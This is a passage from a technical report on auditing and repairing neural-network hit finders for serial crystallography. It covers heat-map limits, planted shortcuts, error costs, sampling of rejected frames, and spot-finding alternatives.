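Compact artefacts are visible in a heat map only if its resolution is fine enough. For example, *When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook on medical imaging from the MICCAI Educational Challenge, trained a network on chest X-rays marked with a bright square, in one corner for pneumonia and in the opposite corner for healthy lungs. The network classified all the marked test images correctly, but only 67.1% of the unmarked ones.

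The square covered 1.6% of the image. For one marked X-ray, it contained almost all of the heat in the occlusion map, 57% in the integrated gradients map and 26% in the plain gradient map. It contained only 2% of the heat in the Grad-CAM map, barely more than if the heat were spread evenly, although removing the mark lowered the probability of pneumonia from 100% to 40%. These results come from one image and one network, but a hot pixel cluster would be much harder for Grad-CAM to isolate in Ke and colleagues' network, where it would fill less than 0.02% of a cell.

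Even on a sharp map, a reviewer may mistake a cluster of hot pixels for a Bragg spot. The reviewer needs several frames to tell them apart, because Bragg spots move with the crystal's orientation while the cluster stays in place. Averaging the maps of many hits should make the cluster obvious.

Diffuse artefacts are hard to see because their effect is divided among so many pixels. Suppose that 40 Bragg spots of nine pixels each add 6 to the log-odds of a hit, while a hot pixel cluster and a higher background level add 3 each. If a map divides each contribution evenly among its pixels, the values in a 720 × 720 image are:

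| Feature | Total contribution | Pixels | Value per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bragg spots | 6 | 360 | 0.017 |
| Hot pixel cluster | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Background level | 3 | 518,400 | 0.000006 |

On this map, the cluster is 20 times stronger than the spots, while the background is almost 3,000 times weaker. A display with 256 shades would show the background as zero, although the background contributes half as much to the decision as all the spots together. A coarse map doesn't solve this, because the background would add the same amount to every cell, and software that subtracts the map's minimum before colouring it would remove that amount.

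If the background did show up in the heat map, the reviewer would still have to work out why. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with brightness, most of the maps responded to brighter pictures whether or not the network used brightness to decide. To find out, the reviewer would need to see the same frame at several background levels, and the classifier's output at each level would be more informative than its map.

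Whoever plants an artefact should add it to the raw frame, before any preprocessing. Ke and colleagues' preprocessing evens out the background, so it might remove a planted change in background level. If it did, the network couldn't use the change and would have a low spurious score, so reviewers who reported no shortcut shouldn't be counted as having missed one.

The reviewers should work from the list of suspect features they would use in a real audit, and they shouldn't know which artefacts have been planted. Some of the planted artefacts should be on the list and others should not, so that the trial gives a separate detection rate for each kind. A second group of reviewers should see only the frames and the classifier's outputs. If they do as well as the reviewers who see the maps, the maps add nothing to the audit.

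The auditor can plant a water-ring shortcut without editing any frames, by leaving out most of the training hits with weak rings and most of the misses with strong ones. The ring then predicts the label much better than usual. The clean networks should train on the same number of frames, chosen so that ring strength has the same distribution in hits and misses. Because no frames are edited, the network can't learn traces of editing, and the shortcut has the same texture and range of strengths as in a real experiment.

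## Deciding what the classifier may discard

An audit should end in a decision to use the classifier as it is, repair it, restrict it, or replace it. The table shows how the results lead to a decision, using the water ring as an example that could be replaced by any other feature on the list of suspects.

A heat map counts as "on" the spots if it matches the spot mask from its own frame better than masks from other frames and passes the faithfulness checks. An intervention test passes if altering the spots changes the classifier's output but altering the suspect features does not. A transfer test passes if the rates of lost hits and kept misses stay acceptable in an experiment like the planned one. The auditor should set these limits in advance and count any test that was not run as failed.

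| Map | Intervention | Transfer | What the audit report may state | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Passed | Passed | "The output depended on the Bragg spots and not on the listed features, and the error rates were acceptable in a second experiment." | Use |
| On | Passed | Failed | "The output depended on the spots in familiar frames, but the error rates were too high in a second experiment." | Restrict |
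| On | Failed | Passed | "The output depends on the water ring, which the map did not reveal. The second experiment may share this shortcut." | Repair |
| On | Failed | Failed | "The output depends on the water ring, and the error rates were too high in a second experiment. The map revealed neither problem." | Replace, unless a repaired version passes |
| Off | Passed | Passed | "The output depended on the spots. The map is misleading, or it marks a feature that we have not tested." | Test the marked region, then use |
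| Off | Passed | Failed | "The output depended on the spots in familiar frames. The region that the map marks may help to explain the errors elsewhere." | Restrict |
| Off | Failed | Passed | "The output depends on the water ring. The second experiment may share this shortcut." | Repair |
| Off | Failed | Failed | "The output depends on the water ring, and the error rates were too high in a second experiment." | Replace, unless a repaired version passes |

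The heat map affects how the decision is worded and may suggest another test, but it never determines what the classifier may discard. A facility can restrict a classifier to certain detectors and delivery systems, or to certain tasks, such as displaying a live hit rate while another program decides what to delete.

### What the errors cost

Ke and colleagues compared their network with the DIALS spot finder on all five datasets, using the expert's labels. Hits include maybes here.

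| Dataset | Hits lost by network | Hits lost by spot finder | Misses kept by network | Misses kept by spot finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L498 | 31.0% | 87.2% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| LG36 | 8.9% | 22.3% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| LN84 | 1.5% | 30.1% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| LN83 | 1.5% | 14.2% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| LO19 | 5.2% | 19.4% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The network lost fewer hits in every dataset, while the spot finder kept fewer misses in all but LG36. Part of the difference comes from the spot finder's settings. It required at least 14 spots in LN83, but the expert accepted images with four, so a lower minimum would have saved some hits but also kept more misses.

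These percentages have very different consequences when hits are rare. The next table applies the LN83 rates, including those of Nawaz and colleagues, to the European XFEL experiment with a 0.4% hit rate, which recorded 14,445 hits and 3,201,171 misses. The table is only an illustration, because the two experiments differ in protein, detector and definition of a hit.

| Method | Hits lost | Misses kept | Share of kept frames that are hits |
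|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues' network | 217 | 99,000 | 12.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 2,080 | 208,000 | 5.6% |
| AlexNet | 3,540 | 487,000 | 2.2% |
| DIALS spot finder | 2,050 | 3,200 | 79% |

AlexNet loses more hits than the spot finder and keeps about 150 times as many misses, so there is no reason to use it here. Ke and colleagues' network saves about 1,830 more hits than the spot finder but stores 96,000 more misses, or roughly 52 for each extra hit. It is the better choice if saving one more hit is worth storing about 52 more misses.

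The figure of 217 lost hits is very uncertain because Ke and colleagues tested each network on only 600 frames. If about a fifth of the LN83 test frames were hits or maybes, as in the whole dataset, a loss of 1.5% is about two frames out of 123. The 95% confidence interval for that loss is 0.2% to 5.8%, or 30 to 830 lost hits.

A facility can also move the cut-off. Suppose that losing a hit costs *k* times as much as storing a miss. If *p* is the true probability that a frame is a hit, the facility should keep the frame when

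*p*/(1 − *p*) > 1/*k*

The network's output differs from this probability because Ke and colleagues trained on batches with about equal numbers of hits, maybes and misses, or two frames with crystals for every miss. The European XFEL experiment had only 0.0045 frames with crystals for every miss. If the outputs were accurate for the training batches, the odds need to be multiplied by 0.0045/2 to fit the experiment. About one in 440 frames with an output of 0.5 would then be a hit, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 already suits a facility that considers losing one hit as bad as keeping 440 misses.

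Another option is to keep a frame if either the network or the spot finder classifies it as a hit. If their errors were independent, only about 31 hits would be lost. Faint hits are probably hard for both to detect, so the real number would be higher, but it couldn't exceed the network's 217. The combination would keep at most 102,000 misses, only 3% more than the network alone.

### Keeping a sample of the rejected frames

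A facility can measure its losses without any heat maps by keeping a random sample of the rejected frames and searching it with slower, more careful software. If a fraction *f* of the rejected frames are hits, the chance that *n* random frames include at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one missed hit, the sample size *n* must be about 3/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of rejected frames that are hits. In the illustration, Ke and colleagues' network rejects about 3.1 million frames, of which 217 are hits, so the sample needs about 43,000 frames. AlexNet loses so many hits that 2,300 frames would be enough. A small sample can therefore reveal a bad classifier, but finding no hits in it doesn't show that a classifier is good.

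Finding one lost hit shows that losses occur, but not how many. *Jungfraujoch* (Duan, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that can keep a larger sample of frames. It processes 2,000 frames per second from a nine-megapixel detector, and can be set to save every frame it indexes plus a random 5% of the rest as a control. With a concentrated lysozyme sample, in which about 17% of frames could be indexed, this setting reduced the stored data about fourfold.

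If a facility kept 5% of the frames that Ke and colleagues' network rejects in the illustration, it would store 155,000 extra frames, more than the 113,000 that the network keeps. The sample would contain about 11 hits that the network had wrongly rejected. If the facility found exactly 11, it would estimate that the network had lost 220 hits in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 110 to 390. Facilities with very low hit rates may prefer a smaller sample and a less precise estimate.

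The software that searches the sample will also miss some hits. When Duan and colleagues saved every frame of one dataset, their live system indexed 96.1% of the frames that the CrystFEL software indexed afterwards. It failed to index the other 2,027. A 5% control sample would have contained about 100 of these. Duan and colleagues caution that neither program's result is definitive, so a person should inspect some of the frames that both programs reject.

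The lost hits can also reveal a shortcut. If they have weaker water rings than kept hits with equally bright spots, the classifier may be using the ring. The spots have to be equally bright because a weak X-ray pulse dims both the ring and the spots.

### Oversampling near the cut-off

Most rejected frames are obvious misses, so a purely random sample contains few lost hits. A facility can find more by sampling heavily from frames that the classifier narrowly rejected.

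Suppose 62,000 of the 3.1 million rejected frames have outputs near the cut-off, and these include 174 of the 217 lost hits. The other 43 are among the remaining 3.04 million frames. A uniform sample of 43,000 rejected frames would contain about three lost hits. If the facility instead took half its sample from each group, it would expect to find about 60 lost hits near the cut-off and 0.3 elsewhere.

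Each lost hit must then be weighted by its chance of selection. If *π*ᵢ is the probability that frame *i* enters the sample, the estimated total is

*L* = Σᵢ 1/*π*ᵢ

where the sum covers the lost hits found in the sample. A hit found near the cut-off counts as 2.9 lost hits, because the facility sampled 35% of that group. One found elsewhere counts as 141.

Oversampling therefore works well for monitoring borderline errors but poorly for finding confident ones, which a shortcut can easily cause. In the example, the chance of finding any of the 43 confident errors is only 26%, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 212,000 frames from that group. It would be more efficient to also oversample frames with a suspect feature, such as a weak water ring, or to run a spot finder on every rejected frame before deleting it.

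### Repairing the classifier

*Masking* sets the same pixels to a constant value in every frame so the network can't use them. It suits artefacts in fixed positions, such as tile borders and hot pixels, but not the water ring, because Bragg spots can lie on top of it. Masking the tile borders barely helped Ke and colleagues' network, but a facility might still do it, because removing a shortcut often doesn't improve results on familiar frames and may only help on unfamiliar ones.

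Random masks can make a network less dependent on any single region. In *PeakNet*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) covered parts of their training images with 50 randomly placed rectangles measuring 80 to 120 pixels. They also made several other changes to the images, so the effect of the masks alone is unknown.

*Contrast normalisation* has the clearest evidence of any fix for hit finders. Ke and colleagues used it to even out the background, and it greatly improved their results on Rayonix frames. It rescales each pixel using the mean and standard deviation of the whole frame, then again using those of the pixel's neighbourhood. However, it did not remove all information about the water ring from LG36, and it was slow, at about 11 frames per second on eight processor cores.

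*Balanced backgrounds* remove the relationship between a feature and the label. In the earlier example of 1,000 frames, the developers could drop the 400 misses without a water ring, so the ring's presence would no longer predict the label. They would still need to match the ring's strength in hits and misses, by selecting frames or swapping backgrounds.

The new network would not have been trained on frames without a ring and might keep them all. A simple brightness rule could remove most of these frames first, and an auditor could check that rule directly. Ke and colleagues estimate that a new experiment needs only a few hundred labelled images, so labelling is also manageable.

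*Training penalties* discourage the network from responding to the wrong pixels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed one in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They add a term to the loss:

loss = label error + *λ* Σᵢ [*A*ᵢ × ∂(Σ_c log *p*ᶜ)/∂*x*ᵢ]²

Here *A*ᵢ is 1 for a pixel that should not matter and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favours networks with small gradients at the pixels where *A*ᵢ is 1. For a hit finder, the developers would set *A*ᵢ to 0 at the Bragg spots and in a margin around them, so that the network can still compare each spot with its background.

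The penalty may change the map without changing the classifier's behaviour. Suppose a network adds 3 to the log-odds of a hit whenever the ring's strength exceeds 0.5, and the training frames have strengths of either 0.2 or 0.9. The gradient is zero at both values, so there is no penalty and the ring doesn't appear on a gradient map. But replacing a weak ring with a strong one would still add 3 to the log-odds.

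Later tests on medical images support this caution. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained networks to ignore areas outside regions marked by experts. This training could improve results on new data, but the improvement was not closely related to how well the maps matched the marked regions. Developers should therefore judge a repair by repeating the interventions and transfer tests, and never by the kind of map used in training.

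### Replacing it with something easier to inspect

If repairs fail, the facility can switch to a method that outputs the positions of the spots or the lattice that produced them. Such a method can still make mistakes, but a crystallographer can check its output against the frame.

PeakNet labels every pixel as background, Bragg spot or artefact, then groups adjoining spot pixels and reports the centre of each group. A reviewer can see from the labels whether it mistook a streak for a spot. Across seven test runs, CrystFEL indexed 12,591 frames using PeakNet's spots and 12,212 using those from a conventional spot finder that experts had tuned by hand. PeakNet took about 90 milliseconds per frame on the same model of graphics processor (GPU) that Ke and colleagues used.

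*End-to-end deep learning pipeline for real-time Bragg peak segmentation* (Wang, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger system. In a test on 77,023 frames, its largest model led to the indexing of 37.5% of all frames, compared with 36.4% for a spot finder tuned by experts. The paper also reports a speed of 183 frames per second on 40 GPUs, but for a much smaller model, versions of which led to the indexing of only about 32% of frames.

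The most heavily compressed models classified more than 95% of frames as hits, although CrystFEL could index only about a third of those. They would delete almost nothing. This failure is easy to notice from the hit rate and the indexing rate, without a heat map.

Wavelet segmentation needs no training. The method in *Discrete Wavelet Transform for Serial X-ray Crystallography Image Segmentation* repeatedly splits a frame into local averages and local differences, discards the final averages and rebuilds the frame from the differences. With the simplest wavelet and the recommended four rounds, this amounts to subtracting from each pixel the average of its 16 × 16 block. If a block contains a nine-pixel spot, with each pixel 200 photons brighter than an even background, the spot raises the block's average by about 7, so each of its pixels keeps a value of about 193 after the subtraction.

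On 100 simulated frames, the wavelet method found 92% of the spots with almost no false ones, while Cheetah's algorithm peakfinder8 found 24%. Peakfinder8 still found roughly 400 of the about 1,650 spots in each frame, far more than a hit requires, so the missed spots don't imply a similar loss of hits. The wavelet method uses a fixed brightness threshold and produced many false spots once the added noise exceeded about 50 photons, although the intended detector should have less than one photon of noise. Its developers have tested parts of it on programmable hardware but have not yet built a full implementation.

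Real-time indexing checks whether the spots fit a crystal lattice. In *Real-time data processing for serial crystallography experiments*, White, Schoof and colleagues (2025) adapted CrystFEL to process frames in real time at PETRA III, a synchrotron X-ray source in Hamburg. To save time, they used one indexing algorithm and tried each frame only once, although retrying without the weakest spots usually raises the success rate. They also estimated the background from 100 random pixels at each distance from the beam, which cut spot-finding time from 178 to 75 milliseconds.

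The *Report of high data rate macromolecular crystallography (HDRMX) meeting, 23 July 2025* states that the system handled 133 frames per second, each of 16 megapixels, on one computer. *Fast data processing for X-ray crystallography* (White, Schoof and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the system could index more than 1,000 frames per second. The system needs an accurate detector position before the experiment starts.

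Fast indexing usually also requires the dimensions of the crystal's unit cell. *Real-time blind indexing by cross-frame consensus* (Marchesini and Ni, 2026) avoids this requirement by proposing several possible cells for each frame and looking for one that recurs across frames. The program does not choose a cell if the leading candidate has fewer than three votes, less than 2% of all votes, or less than 1.5 times the support of the runner-up.

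| Method | Output that someone can inspect | Reported speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues' network | Three probabilities | 1,280 frames per second on one GPU, or about 11 with normalisation | No spot positions |
| PeakNet (2023) | Labelled pixels and spot positions | 11 frames per second on one GPU | Speed |
| PeakNet pipeline (2025) | Labelled pixels and spot positions | 183 frames per second on 40 GPUs | Smaller models are less accurate |
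| Wavelet segmentation | Filtered frame and spot positions | Not yet measured for a complete system | Sensitive to noise |
| CrystFEL at PETRA III | Spots, lattice and orientation | Over 1,000 frames per second on one computer | Needs accurate detector geometry |
| Jungfraujoch | Spots, lattice and orientation | 2,000 frames per second on one server | Fastest with a known unit cell |
| Blind indexing | Spots, lattice and orientation | 275 frames per second on one GPU, once it has found the cell | Needs several frames to agree on a cell |

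The speeds aren't directly comparable, because the hardware and frame sizes differ.

Deleting every frame that software can't index would also discard hits. In the European XFEL experiment, software could not index 1,971 of the 14,445 hits, about nine times the number that Ke and colleagues' network would lose in the illustration. Better software might later index some of those 1,971.

A whole-frame classifier keeps such frames and doesn't need the detector geometry or the unit cell. It also has an advantage when spots are sparse and tiny, as in L498. Neither Ke and colleagues' network nor the spot finder did well enough there to be used for deleting data, but the network would be much more useful for flagging frames to examine more closely.

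The classifier's other advantage is speed. The wavelet method was designed for a detector that records 35,000 frames per second. To keep up at the published rates, Ke and colleagues' network would need about 28 GPUs and much faster normalisation, while the 2025 PeakNet pipeline would need about 7,700 GPUs. A fast classifier could therefore use a low cut-off to remove the clearest misses and leave the remaining frames to a slower method that reports the spots.
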